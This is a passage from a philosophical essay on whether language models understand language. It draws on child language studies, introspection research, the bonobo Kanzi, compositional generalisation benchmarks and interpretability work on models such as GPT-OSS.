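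Speakers sometimes choose their wording deliberately. Johnson and Lepore, in *Knowledge and Semantic Competence*, compare "Mary saw the student leave" with "Mary saw that the student left". The second can be true even if Mary saw nobody go and only noticed an empty chair. A careful witness who knows about the chair will choose the second sentence because of what it means. Most speakers, Johnson and Lepore point out, cannot explain the principle behind such differences.

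The example of the witness shows that a speaker can use the meanings of whole sentences in her reasoning. It is less clear that she can use the principles of combination in the same way. She prefers one sentence because it would be true and the other false, but she may have no access to whatever in her produced that judgement. A defender of Evans can therefore accept Waights Hickman's argument about sentences and still hold that the principles are tacit. Waights Hickman needs cases where the principle itself, not just its result, affects what the speaker decides to do.

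### Knowledge in a system and knowledge available to it

In "The Cognizer's Innards" (1993), the philosopher Andy Clark and the psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith described how such access might develop. They distinguished knowledge *in* a system from knowledge available *to* it. In their account, a child first masters a skill as a fixed procedure. Later, her mind represents the same knowledge again in a form that other processes can use. She becomes able to put it into words last, so she may use what she knows flexibly before she can say anything about it.

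Karmiloff-Smith asked children to draw a house, and then a house that doesn't exist. Children of about four to six mostly changed the size or shape of parts or left some out. Those of about eight to ten more often moved parts or added parts from something else, such as wings. The younger children could draw houses, but seemed unable to break the procedure into parts they could rearrange. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith thought that the neural networks of the time were stuck at this early stage. A researcher could find useful categories in a network's activations, but the network could use them only for the task it had learned.

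A speaker who can use her knowledge of structure in this way can help a learner who thinks that the librarian in "the librarian is easy to please" is the one doing the pleasing. She can offer him "the book is easy to read", where the book obviously does no reading. She can also teach him that "tough" and "hard" behave like "easy", and look for the same pattern when she learns French. A speaker who can use her knowledge of structure only to interpret sentences can understand all of these examples but cannot offer such help. We naturally say that the first speaker understands more, and this is the best argument for requiring access to structure.

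A speaker who can explain her grammar understands more about English, but it doesn't follow that one who can't fails to understand the sentence. The four-year-old who cannot explain her own grammar still knows what "dogs chase cats" means, and can use it to decide which animal to rescue. It is more defensible to require only that a user be able to use a sentence's meaning for purposes other than the one at hand, whether or not she has any access to its structure. The woman who is astonished by her score in Hungarian fails this requirement, and the two-year-old meets it to some degree. Defenders of shared causes can accept it, and a system with no conscious experience might meet it.

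### What a self-report could test

These requirements call for different kinds of self-report, and a report about the process of interpretation is the least useful for most of them.

| Requirement | Report that could bear on it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious experience of meaning | A description of the experience | The user may be repeating how other people describe theirs |
| Being able to tell whether one understands | A prediction, for each new sentence, of whether one will interpret it correctly | The user may be judging how hard the sentence looks, which an outsider could also do |
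| Access to meaning or structure in reasoning | An explanation of the sentence, backed up by corrections, teaching or use in a new task | The user may have access but lack the words to explain it |

The man in the Chinese Room can report how he produces his answers without grasping what they mean, while an ordinary speaker grasps meaning without knowing how they process language. So if a language model gives a false account of how it processed a sentence, that is no evidence that it lacks experience of meaning, and an accurate account does not show that it has any. Kim similarly treats capturing the structure of the world, having access to one's own internal states, and having experiences as separate dimensions of understanding. Success on one may therefore tell us little about the others.

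A model's accurate report of its own processing could matter more to access. If the report came from the state it described, and the model could use the same information to find and correct its mistakes, the model would have access to some knowledge of its processing. That knowledge would still be about how the model handles a sentence, not what the sentence means.

### Linguistic skill and moral status

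Many people think that a being's moral status, its claim to have others consider its interests for its own sake, depends at least partly on whether it can feel anything. The word "understand" has two senses in the argument that a machine that talks well must understand, that whatever understands is conscious, and that we therefore owe the machine consideration. If understanding is competence of the right kind, linguistic skill may be good evidence for it, but it need not involve consciousness. If understanding requires conscious experience, linguistic skill alone does not establish it.

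We also can't safely infer that a conscious system understands language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* mentions the possibility of a robot with the consciousness, desires and beliefs of a dog but no understanding of language. Such a robot might suffer even though it would fail every test of linguistic competence. A fluent system might pass all of these tests without feeling anything.

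## What competent people can and cannot report

Nobody seriously doubts that healthy adults understand the ordinary sentences of their own language, or that four-year-olds understand many of them. A theory of understanding that implies otherwise is probably wrong. We can therefore test the awareness accounts by finding out what these adults and children can report about the symbols they use.

### Children and invented words

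A child who says "dogs" may have memorised the word. To rule this out, Berko used made-up words in *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (1958). She showed each child a picture of a birdlike creature and called it a wug, then showed two of them and asked the child to complete the sentence "There are two ___". About eighty children between four and seven took the full test, and Berko judged their answers against those of twelve adults. The children said "wugs" 91% of the time. They had never heard the word, so they must have worked it out from what they already knew about plurals.

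Although 91% of the children knew that the plural of "glass" is "glasses", only 36% said "tasses" when Berko asked for the plural of "tass". Most of the others repeated "tass". If they had formed other plurals only by copying words like "bugs", they should have found it just as easy to copy "glasses". Berko concluded that the children had a simpler rule than adults have. They added an "s" or "z" sound to most nouns, but treated a noun that already ended in a similar sound as plural.

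Berko did not ask the children to state their rule, though she thought it would be interesting to try. Most of them probably could not have done so. Few adults have noticed that "cats" ends in an "s" sound and "dogs" in a "z" sound, although they pronounce them that way every day.

The children in Berko's study were much better at making a new compound word than at explaining familiar ones. When she asked them to explain compounds, such as why a blackboard is called a blackboard, only 13% of their answers explained the name by its parts. More often they said what the thing was for, or just that it was a blackboard. They said birthdays got their name from presents or cake, and only 2% of the answers mentioned a day. One child thought that Friday was the day for fried fish. But when Berko showed them a dog covered with "quirks" and asked what kind of dog it was, 64% called it a "quirk dog".

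The comparison is not quite fair, because a child can learn "blackboard" as a single word and never need its parts. Adults do this too. One of Berko's college graduates explained that a handkerchief is something you hold in your hand when you go "kerchoo", but presumably used the word as competently as anyone else.

The children were partly aware of how well they were doing. Some said "That's a hard one" and thought for a while, or corrected their first answer. But 62% said "one tass, two tass" as if they had no doubt. They could notice that a word was difficult without noticing that their rule gave the wrong result.

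### Judging a sentence before explaining it

Children can judge sentences before they can explain their judgements. In "The Emergence of the Child as Grammarian" (1972), the psychologists Lila Gleitman, Henry Gleitman and Elizabeth Shipley described a game in which two-year-olds said whether a sentence was "good" or "silly". The children were more likely to accept "Bring me the ball" than "Ball me the bring", but they also accepted many jumbled sentences.

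Children between five and eight could sometimes say what was wrong with a sentence. A seven-year-old who heard "Boy is at the door" replied that this would be all right if his name was Boy. She had found an exception to the rule that a singular noun like "boy" needs a word such as "a" or "the" before it, though she had not stated the rule. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith would predict roughly this order, in which children use a rule first and explain it last.

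Children can respond correctly to "Bring me the ball" several years before they can explain the sentence's structure, which suggests that understanding a sentence doesn't require the ability to explain it. A two-year-old who calls a sentence silly may have a little of the transparency that Zagzebski requires. But her judgements are very unreliable, and she responds to requests much better than she assesses them, so her understanding can hardly consist in those judgements.

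### Sorting strings of letters

In 1967 the psychologist Arthur Reber published an experiment that seemed to show adults learning a grammar they could not describe. According to *Implicit Learning*, by Paul Reber, Batterink and colleagues, he wanted a laboratory version of language learning. He used a finite-state grammar, which we can picture as a set of points joined by arrows, each labelled with a letter. Following the arrows from start to finish spells out a grammatical string. In a small grammar, every string might begin with T, continue with any number of Ps, and end with XS. TXS and TPPXS would be grammatical, but TPSX would not.

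Participants first memorised grammatical strings without knowing of any rules. Then they learned that rules existed and sorted new strings as grammatical or ungrammatical. According to a course page from Emory University, people usually get 70–80% right in experiments like this, where guessing would give 50%. They generally cannot say what the rules are. On the view that Abrams and Reber (1988) call standard, they unconsciously acquire abstract knowledge of rules. If so, they are rather like Evans's word-by-word speakers, with internal states that they use but cannot describe.

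Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, proposed that participants learn something much simpler, namely which letters often occur next to each other. Someone who has studied strings from the small grammar above could reject TPSX just because she has never seen PS or SX. She would have more trouble with PXS. It is ungrammatical because it doesn't begin with T, but both its pairs, PX and XS, are familiar.

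Perruchet and Pacteau tested strings of this type, in which every pair was permissible but some were in the wrong place. Participants were extremely poor at judging them, though still better than chance. In another experiment, participants' recognition of the pairs they had seen was enough to account for how well they sorted whole strings. Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, likewise found that people's judgements of isolated parts of strings could account for their performance.

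After Reber and others objected, Perruchet and Pacteau (1991) replied in *Implicit Acquisition of Abstract Knowledge About Artificial Grammar* that knowledge of pairs and triples still explained the standard results. Some defenders of abstract learning relied on experiments in which people studied strings in one set of letters and then sorted strings in another, where familiar pairs seem useless. In later simulations, however, a program that used only pairs and triples from the original strings did this considerably better than people do. The small success with misplaced pairs may reflect some knowledge beyond pairs, but far less than knowledge of a grammar.

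Reber's participants are therefore a poor example of people who know a rule but cannot report it. Most of them probably could not describe the grammar because they had not learned it. They had learned pairs of letters, and could often say whether they had seen a given pair before. The strings also had no meaning, so sorting them correctly did not involve understanding them the way a speaker understands "dogs chase cats". Before concluding that a user cannot report a rule, we need evidence that the user knows it. Berko's evidence is better because the children's mistakes, as well as their successes, fitted a particular rule.

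### Wrong about one's own reasons

Explaining how one arrived at a particular answer is different from explaining a rule. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. In one of their experiments, 81 students memorised word pairs, such as "ocean" and "moon", and then answered apparently unrelated questions, such as one asking them to name a detergent. Memorising the pairs raised the average frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but almost never mentioned them when asked why they had given an answer. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

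When the experimenters asked directly, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably influenced them. But these reports were not very informative. For some answers, no students reported an influence, though the pairs had clearly had one. For others, more than twice as many students reported an influence as had probably been affected.

In a better-known study, 52 passers-by chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. None mentioned position, and when the interviewer suggested it, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

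Nisbett and Wilson think that people explain their own responses much as they would explain someone else's, by looking for a plausible cause. These explanations can be correct, because a plausible cause is sometimes the real one. But an outsider with the same beliefs about why people buy stockings, for example, could explain a purchase equally well. So an accurate report does not by itself show privileged access, meaning information about oneself that an outsider could not get as easily.

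The studies do not measure how often people are wrong about themselves in everyday life. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations where they expected people to make mistakes, but add that their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports. Other psychologists complained that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes they had in mind. A reanalysis of a related study by Nisbett and a colleague found that participants did have some access to the causes of their judgements.

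More recently, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a mental process with the process itself. A shopper may report correctly that she chose the last pair of stockings because it seemed the softest. She doesn't know that its position made it seem softer, but her ignorance concerns what influenced her decision, not how she made it. This is a fair objection to the broader conclusions people have drawn from the stockings study, though the shopper is still unaware of much that produced her answer.

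People may also report more accurately on choices that they think through. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) describes five studies in which participants chose between options with several features, as people do when renting a home, and then reported how they had decided. The researchers used computer models to infer each person's method from their choices and compared it with the report. Morris describes the results as evidence that people can introspect on how they choose. That is quite believable for someone who weighs rent against location, but it gives us no reason to think that the same person could report how she worked out, in half a second, who does the pleasing in "the librarian is easy to please".

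Even Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know a great deal about the *contents* of their minds, including what they are attending to, what they feel and what they plan to do. They describe an acquaintance who claimed to know exactly how he had remembered his mother's maiden name. He said he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. This was probably true, but the surname was only an intermediate result, and he could not say how he had remembered it. In much the same way, a speaker can say what a sentence means but not how they arrived at that meaning.

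### A bonobo's missing structure

Kanzi, a bonobo who died in 2025, could not give a spoken report of anything. He communicated with people through a keyboard of symbols and mastered almost 400 of them, according to the Linguistic Discovery article *Did Kanzi the bonobo understand language?*. In 1993 Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and her colleagues published a study comparing his understanding of spoken English with that of a two-year-old girl. They gave him 660 commands, many of them deliberately odd, such as "put the pine needles in the refrigerator". For 416 of these, the speaker stood behind a one-way mirror so that Kanzi could not pick up cues from her movements. He carried out a little over 70% of the commands correctly, and the girl about two-thirds.

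A listener can obey many of these commands without any grammar, by taking the meanings of the main words and fitting them together in whatever way makes most sense. For example, there is only one sensible way to combine putting, pine needles and a refrigerator. The linguist Robert Truswell calls this strategy "semantic soup", according to *Origins and Evolution of Language Week 6 tutorial*, a set of teaching notes from the University of Edinburgh.

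The strategy does not help with commands that make equal sense with the nouns swapped, such as "Pour the Coke in the lemonade" and "Pour the lemonade in the Coke". The study included twenty such pairs, and Savage-Rumbaugh's group scored Kanzi's responses to 31 of the 40 commands as correct. The psychologist Clive Wynne called their scoring far too generous. In one case Kanzi held a jug of water near a bowl of lettuce, and poured the water on the raisins only after the speaker repeated the command.

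Schoenemann (2022), in *Evidence of Grammatical Knowledge in Apes*, answers that most of Kanzi's errors, such as confusing raisins with lettuce, had nothing to do with word order. He counts fourteen pairs of commands in which Kanzi responded to both as the word order required. Someone who understood the words but guessed at the order would average five. Accepting Wynne's objections lowers Kanzi's count to ten, but a guesser would do at least that well only about once in seventy attempts. The evidence comes from a single bonobo, and the experimenters decided during the test when to repeat or reword a command, but it is hard to explain all of the results by guessing.

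In *Order but no Structure in Bonobo English*, Truswell agrees that Kanzi was sensitive to word order but argues that he lacked an ability nearly every human listener has, to treat a group of words as a unit. Kanzi correctly followed only about one in five commands that joined two noun phrases, such as "Fetch the ball and the rock", while the girl did about as well on these as on the rest. To understand such a command, a listener has to treat "the ball and the rock" as one unit and apply the verb to all of it. Kanzi also had trouble with function words, the small words that mainly show how other words fit together.

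Truswell's explanation, that Kanzi could use the order of words but could not group them into larger phrases, fits both what he did well and what he did badly. Having two nouns in a sentence can't by itself have been the problem, since "Pour the Coke in the lemonade" also has two. Fetching two things may have put more strain on his memory or patience, but the girl managed it when she was only two.

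Kanzi mostly could not interpret one common type of sentence, and nobody had to ask him how he interpreted sentences to discover this. The comparison with the girl also shows why an overall score can mislead. Hers was slightly lower than his, but she was the better user of compositional symbols because she could interpret sentences of this type.

### The parity argument

These cases are relevant to an argument about language models that we can call the parity argument. People understand sentences although they cannot report the structure of those sentences or how they interpret them, so it would be inconsistent to deny that a model understands on the grounds that it cannot report these things either.

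Berko's children are good evidence that people can understand symbols without being able to report how they work, since they formed plurals by a rule they had almost certainly never put into words. Nisbett and Wilson's students extend this to false reports, because a student who named Tide and gave the wrong reason still knew what a detergent was. Likewise, a model that gives a false account of how it reached an answer may have understood the question. Reber's experiment adds very little, because his participants probably had no grammar to report.

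The best reply is that people can usually say what a sentence means and usually notice when they don't understand one, and that these abilities matter more than being able to report how the sentence works. Someone who tells you that the librarian is easy to please will object if you report her as saying that he is eager to please. If you call him lugubrious and she doesn't know the word, she can ask what it means. These abilities let her find and correct her mistakes. Both concern meaning rather than structure or process, so the studies of what people cannot report give little reason to doubt them.

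People do not always notice when they have failed to understand. "More people have been to Paris than I have" sounds fine to most English speakers until they try to say what it means. Because they discover the problem by trying to paraphrase the sentence, such examples do not refute the reply. Users who cannot paraphrase anything are a harder case. A two-year-old shows what she takes a sentence to mean by acting on it, and when she fails to understand, she may show it only by hesitating. Kanzi hesitated too. When a speaker told him to put the tomatoes in the melon, he looked around in what seemed to be puzzlement, and did it once she had reworded the command. So a user need not put its understanding into words, as long as it can show what it takes a sentence to mean and can sometimes notice when it has failed to understand.

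Language models do not automatically fail this requirement. They often paraphrase sentences and ask for clarification, but they learned from people who did the same, so we have to ask whether a model's paraphrase depends on its own interpretation of the sentence, and whether it expresses doubt more often when it is mistaken. If a model were equally confident whether its interpretation was right or wrong, the parity argument would not excuse it, because most adults are better than that at detecting their own failures. The parity argument also does not answer a defender of Searle, because it is about what users can report and not what they experience.

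The argument does establish that an inability to explain grammar or internal processing is not, by itself, a reason to deny that a model understands a sentence, but it gives no positive reason to think that the model does. We credit people with understanding because of many other things they can do, and we need similar evidence to credit a model with it. A high score on a large collection of sentences is not enough, because Kanzi had one too, and it hid the fact that he could not interpret "the ball and the rock".

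## Whether language models combine meanings or memorise

Language models are trained on so much text that a sentence they interpret correctly, or one very like it, may have appeared in their training many times. A high score can therefore be misleading, for a reason that hardly applies to Kanzi's score. To address this, researchers test models on combinations that their training almost certainly did not include. They also study the models' activations, sometimes only decoding information from them and sometimes changing that information to see whether the answer changes to match. Only changing the information can reveal the sort of causes that interested Evans and Davies.

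### Learning to jump twice

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni's *Generalization without systematicity* (2017, formally published in 2018) introduced SCAN, a test in which a network has to translate simple commands into sequences of actions, so that "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. In one version, the training examples use "walk", "run" and "look" in many kinds of commands, but "jump" only by itself, translated as JUMP. The network then has to translate commands such as "jump twice". Anyone who has understood "walk twice" will answer JUMP JUMP. This version is nearly the same as Evans's test with an eleventh name.

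Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, which process words one after another and were then the usual design for language. The networks were almost perfect when the commands were divided at random between training and test. The best network got about 1% right on new commands containing "jump", and the best score was about 20% on commands that required longer sequences of actions than any in training.

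The networks' errors were not obviously unreasonable. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) points out that the networks had memorised biases that exist in the training data. "Jump" always occurred alone there, so a network that treated it as a complete command had learned a real pattern, though not the one the researchers wanted. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) raises the opposite objection, that a network could do well on SCAN without generalising in any strong sense.

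Lake, Baroni and João Loula then made the test fairer in *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018). The training data already contained every word in combination, and only the arrangement, such as "jump around right", was new. The networks generalised much more but still failed where they needed a rule. Convolutional networks, another design, did better still. But according to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), their errors were unsystematic, which suggests that they had not fully learned any of the rules. A speaker who lacked the rule for "around" would get every command containing it wrong.

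Five years after SCAN, Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, trained a network on many tiny languages instead of one. In each language, the network saw a few examples and had to interpret new combinations of words. For example, if "dax" means a red circle, "dax fep" means three red circles, and "zup" means a yellow circle, then "zup fep" should mean three yellow circles. On tasks like this, people gave the systematic answer about 81% of the time and the network about 82%.

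Researchers call this kind of training meta-learning, because the network learns how to learn a new language from examples. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* describes a network that, after meta-learning, could handle combinations of colours and animals missing from its examples. Like people, it also did better when similar examples were grouped than when they were mixed. Practice at recombining seems to be what makes a network systematic. Griffiths and colleagues add that neither perfectly systematic training data nor a new architecture is enough.

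Developers don't deliberately include such exercises in a language model's first stage of training, but Russin and colleagues suggest that this stage can itself work as a kind of meta-learning. This is plausible because people often introduce a term in a text and then use it in new sentences, and a model that picks up the term quickly will predict those sentences better. All these results concern behaviour. They show that training can determine whether a network passes Evans's test, but not what is inside a network that passes.

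### Languages invented for the test

Language models are harder to test than small networks because their training text includes so much. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, dealt with this by inventing languages with features that are rare or unknown in real ones. They described the rules in ordinary English and gave no examples of correct output. The title refers to the view that language models only stitch together word sequences they have often seen.

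One experiment used a list of letter pairs that are very rare in English. The researchers asked language models for an ordinary story, then for an ordinary story with the list included in the prompt, and finally for a story in a new language built from the listed pairs. If the models only echoed their prompts, the list should have had much the same effect in the second and third cases. The table gives the median share of each story's letter pairs that came from the list, excluding the models' commentary around the story.

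| Model | Ordinary story | Ordinary story, list in prompt | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 57% |
| OLMo-2 | 0% | 0.6% | 71% |
| Qwen3, with written reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 63% |

The models echoed the list slightly, but the instructions for using it had a much larger effect. Llama-3, which had not been fine-tuned to follow instructions, showed no reliable difference between the second and third cases.

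Another experiment comes closer to testing composition. Models had to translate between two invented languages while observing about fifteen constraints. In the first language, verbs ended in "-qw" for the past, "-jx" for the present and "-kz" for the future. In the second, "-jx" marked the past, "-kz" the present and "-qw" the future. A model that copied the ending of a past-tense verb would therefore put the verb in the future tense. Every model's answers were closer to the correct translation than random strings were, and some produced exact matches.

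A harder version had about seventeen constraints and replaced most letters with digits and punctuation, so a correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. On a scale where 1 means an answer has the same short runs of characters as the correct one, Qwen3 had a median score of 0.65 when it wrote out its reasoning first. GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo-2 and Llama-3 scored zero.

A stored list of sentences cannot explain the models' successes, because the researchers invented the languages themselves. They also searched eight large collections of training text for nineteen strings from the prompts and answers, and found only one, in unrelated contexts. But Zimmerman and colleagues claim only that models can sometimes follow the meaning of an instruction even when it conflicts with familiar patterns, and they acknowledge that plausible output does not reveal the mechanism behind it. The model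 that did best on the hardest task also worked through the problem in writing, which is more like a student applying rules from a grammar book than a fluent speaker hearing "the librarian is easy to please".

### Words and positions inside a model

If a network represented a sentence by adding up one list of numbers for each word, it could not distinguish "dogs chase cats" from "cats chase dogs", because addition ignores order. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed solving this by giving each position, such as subject or object, its own list of numbers too. Multiplying every number in a word's list by every number in its position's list gives a grid for each word, and the sum of the grids represents the sentence.

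As a small example, let "dogs" be (2, 1) and "cats" be (1, 3), and let the subject position be (1, 0) and the object position (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, the sentences come out differently:

| Sentence | Grid for the subject | Grid for the object | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs chase cats | (2, 0), (1, 0) | (0, 1), (0, 3) | (2, 1), (1, 3) |
| Cats chase dogs | (1, 0), (3, 0) | (0, 2), (0, 1) | (1, 2), (3, 1) |

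The general formula is *W*(Σ *f* ⊗ *r*) + *b*, where *f* is a word's list, *r* is its position's list and ⊗ is the multiplication just described. *W* stretches and turns the sum, and *b* shifts it, so the structure may be there even though nobody could see it by looking at the numbers.

Nobody builds this formula into a language model. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, including Smolensky, tested whether networks learn something like it in training. They fitted the formula to a network's activations, replaced the activations with the formula's output, and checked whether the network's answers stayed right. In their simplest case, ten small networks had learned to reverse lists of letters. A version of the formula that gave each letter a position counted from both ends preserved at least 99.98% of the correct answers. A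 version that recorded only which letters were present did very badly.

They next studied seven language models' activations for the full stop at the end of a sentence. A separate network trained for the purpose could reconstruct sentences like "The spy helped the poet" perfectly from these activations, and equally well from the formula's approximation of them. With more complicated sentences, the formula worked much better when it used positions in the word order than when it used grammatical positions, which recalls Truswell's verdict on Kanzi. But because a separate network did the decoding, the experiment shows only that the structure can be decoded from the activations.

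The most important experiments tested GPT-OSS, a model whose weights OpenAI has made public, on six tasks, including arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting what computer code would do, and turning active sentences into passive ones. This time McCoy and colleagues replaced the model's activations for the input at every layer with ones computed from the formula. The model's accuracy stayed within about 2.4 percentage points of normal. The formula worked best here with positions suited to the task, such as "adjective describing the object", rather than places in the word order.

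The researchers then changed one part of a sentence at a time. For "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the numbers for "polite" as a description of the object and added the numbers for "polite" as a description of the subject. GPT-OSS continued as if it had received "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 types of edit, the model responded as intended 90% of the time on average. Edits that moved adjectives worked 98% of the time, and edits that moved whole relative clauses worked 96% of the time. In a further test, edits that respected only word order mostly failed. The structure therefore helps cause the model's behaviour.

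A model might still be a list speaker of a sort, with one entry for "scientist as subject" and an unrelated one for "scientist as object". McCoy and colleagues tested this by fitting the formula without certain pairs, such as "scientist" as the subject, and then trying it on sentences that contained them. If the model stored each pair separately, the formula would place the unfamiliar words correctly only by chance. Three such words have six possible arrangements, so it would be right one time in six. It did much better in nearly every case, though not for GPT-OSS's arithmetic. The models seem to represent a word in much the same way wherever it occurs and to combine it with positions by a shared method.

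That is close to Davies's causal systematicity, and better evidence of it than the editing of facts about the Eiffel Tower. But the researchers had to decide in advance which positions to look for, and their sentences followed templates. The language tasks were also grammatical exercises. To make a sentence passive, a model has to keep track of who stopped whom, but the task doesn't require any grasp of what an economist is. The experiments therefore test how parts combine, and a historical theorist can still ask what gives the parts their content.

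### Tidy mechanisms and rough shortcuts

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, sort findings about the internal workings of models into three tiers of understanding. The lowest is conceptual understanding, in which a model connects different appearances of the same thing. In their main example, researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in many descriptions, several languages and pictures, and reached full strength only for the bridge. When they amplified the pattern, the model brought up the bridge whatever people asked, including which food at McDonald's has the most calories. The pattern is therefore a cause of what the model writes, but it concerns a single concept rather than a combination of concepts.

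The second tier is understanding the state of the world, which means connecting concepts into facts and tracking changes. The model trained on Othello moves is an example. Researchers could decode the board from its activations, and when they edited those activations to change a square from occupied to empty, the model chose moves that suited the altered board. This structure too causes behaviour, though the only world it represents is a board of sixty-four squares.

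Principled understanding is the highest tier and requires a mechanism that covers a whole class of cases. The induction head, which completes repeated sequences, is a simple step towards it. When a text mentions Michael Jordan, one part of the network marks "Jordan" as the word that followed "Michael". If "Michael" appears again, a later part uses that mark to copy "Jordan". The same mechanism works for strings of random words, so it does not depend on an association between the two names. Beckmann and Queloz regard it as a general procedure that does not yet amount to grasping a principle.

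Models usually use other mechanisms alongside the tidy ones. When Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the words "plays" and "sport" raise the probability of every sport, and the name separately raises the probability of basketball. The Othello model seems to build its representation of the board partly from many local rules, some of which apply only when a piece has just been placed on a particular square. Models do ordinary addition with a similar mixture of methods.

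Beckmann and Queloz do not think that relying on many rules of thumb disqualifies models from understanding. They argue that people look for a few simple principles partly because they can't keep a thousand rules of thumb in mind, and that a model has no such limit. Their point seems right, though limited. A collection of shortcuts differs from a phrase book if each one helps with many different sentences, and Evans never required the shared causes to be elegant.

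Shortcuts do affect how models judge syllogisms. Researchers found a circuit that correctly follows the logical form of an argument, but associations with the argument's content can override it. A model is more likely to accept a valid argument about apples and fruit than one of the same form which concludes that some apples are institutions. A model could similarly misread "the cat was chased by the mouse" if associations about cats and mice outweigh the grammar. Researchers therefore need to measure how often a mechanism for combining meanings determines the answer, as well as show that it exists. Griffiths and colleagues note that beliefs about the world interfere with human judgements of validity too.

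### When a rule replaces memorised answers

The evidence so far has come from finished models. To see structure develop, researchers save copies of a network, called checkpoints, at intervals during training and examine each one. Beckmann and Queloz describe a 2023 study in which Neel Nanda and colleagues did this with a small transformer trained on addition that wraps around, as on a clock. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. Their clock had 113 positions, so 55 + 71 was 13 (126 minus 113).

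The network soon got every training example right by memorising the answers, but it remained poor at sums it had not seen. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums shot up to nearly 100%.

By then the network represented numbers as turns around a circle. Adding 55 and 71 means turning 55 steps and then another 71, which goes past the starting point and stops at 13. A network can do this with multiplication and addition, because cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*, and the sine has a similar formula. A single circle did not separate 13 clearly enough from 12 and 14, so the network used five circles, turning at different speeds, and only the right answer scored highly on all of them.

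Nanda's group disabled either this circuit or everything else at different points in training, and found that the change was less sudden than it looked. The circuit grew while the network still relied mostly on memorised answers, and accuracy on new sums jumped only as the network got rid of what it had memorised. The networks did not make the change without weight decay, a training penalty on large weights that discourages storing thousands of separate answers.

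We can thus watch a list speaker become more like a word-by-word speaker and identify what in its training caused the change. Disabling the circuit damaged the network's answers, so the circuit helped produce them. But this was a one-layer network learning a single exact rule. English has exceptions and idioms, so memorising some phrases remains useful to a model however long it trains. There is also some evidence of abrupt change in language models. Catherine Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that induction heads form quite suddenly, early in training, just as models become much better at using the earlier part of a text. But these heads were shown copying repeated sequences, which is very different from interpreting a new sentence.

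### The same picture from two histories

Training can also leave differences that don't show in a network's output. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Akarsh Kumar and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images over many generations by choosing the ones they found interesting. Nobody had set out to make a skull. The researchers trained the other network in the usual way, by adjusting its weights until it reproduced the finished picture.

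The two networks produced identical outputs but worked very differently inside. In the evolved network, changing a single weight could open the skull's jaw or close one of its eyes. In the conventionally trained one, such changes mostly deformed the picture, because the information about each feature was scattered and mixed up with the rest. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured, entangled representation, and worry that large models have it too and that it could make them worse at generalising, creating and learning new things.

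The comparison covers only one picture, and the networks are tiny compared with a language model. Beckmann and Queloz also point out that weight decay can lead to a unified mechanism even when a network trains towards a fixed target, as it did with the clock sums. Still, the comparison gives a real example of what Evans and Block could only imagine, two systems that do exactly the same thing for different internal reasons. It also shows that these reasons can come from how each system developed.

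That is not evidence that history also partly constitutes meaning, because the historical view's distinctive claim is about systems with the same structure and different pasts, and these two networks differ in structure. The clock sums do not test that claim either, since weight decay explains only how the network acquired its circuit.

### New and longer combinations

The strongest evidence that models do not combine meanings comes from cases where they seem to have the right structure but cannot extend it to new examples. McCoy and colleagues discuss experiments by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, who trained networks to turn English sentences into representations of their meaning. If "hedgehog" had appeared only as a subject in training, the networks often made mistakes when it appeared as an object. A network that combined words and positions as the formula describes should not have this difficulty.

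McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop compositional representations only for combinations in their training data. They illustrate this with word2vec, an early program that gave each word a list of numbers. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" supposedly gave a result close to the list for "queen". But the program was only a lookup table, so if "queen" had been missing from its training text, it would have had no meaningful list for that word, however orderly its other entries were.

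This complicates the favourable results for GPT-OSS. The researchers withheld "scientist" as a subject only from their formula, and the model itself had probably seen the word in every grammatical position. The experiment therefore shows that the model's representations are orderly, but not that the model could use a word in new positions after seeing it in only one, which Evans considered the more telling test. The invented languages provide some evidence on this, because models had to use new forms straight away, but their results were uneven.

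Lake and Baroni's 2023 network passed the "jump" test almost perfectly, but it got none right when the correct sequence of actions was longer than those it had trained on. People have trouble with long sentences too, and Griffiths and colleagues suggest that some failures of networks may also reflect limited memory. They concluded in 2025 that the gap between networks and people in compositionality was smaller than ever but still there. One remaining failure they mention is that a misspelling or a change of capitals can make a model respond unsafely to a dangerous request.

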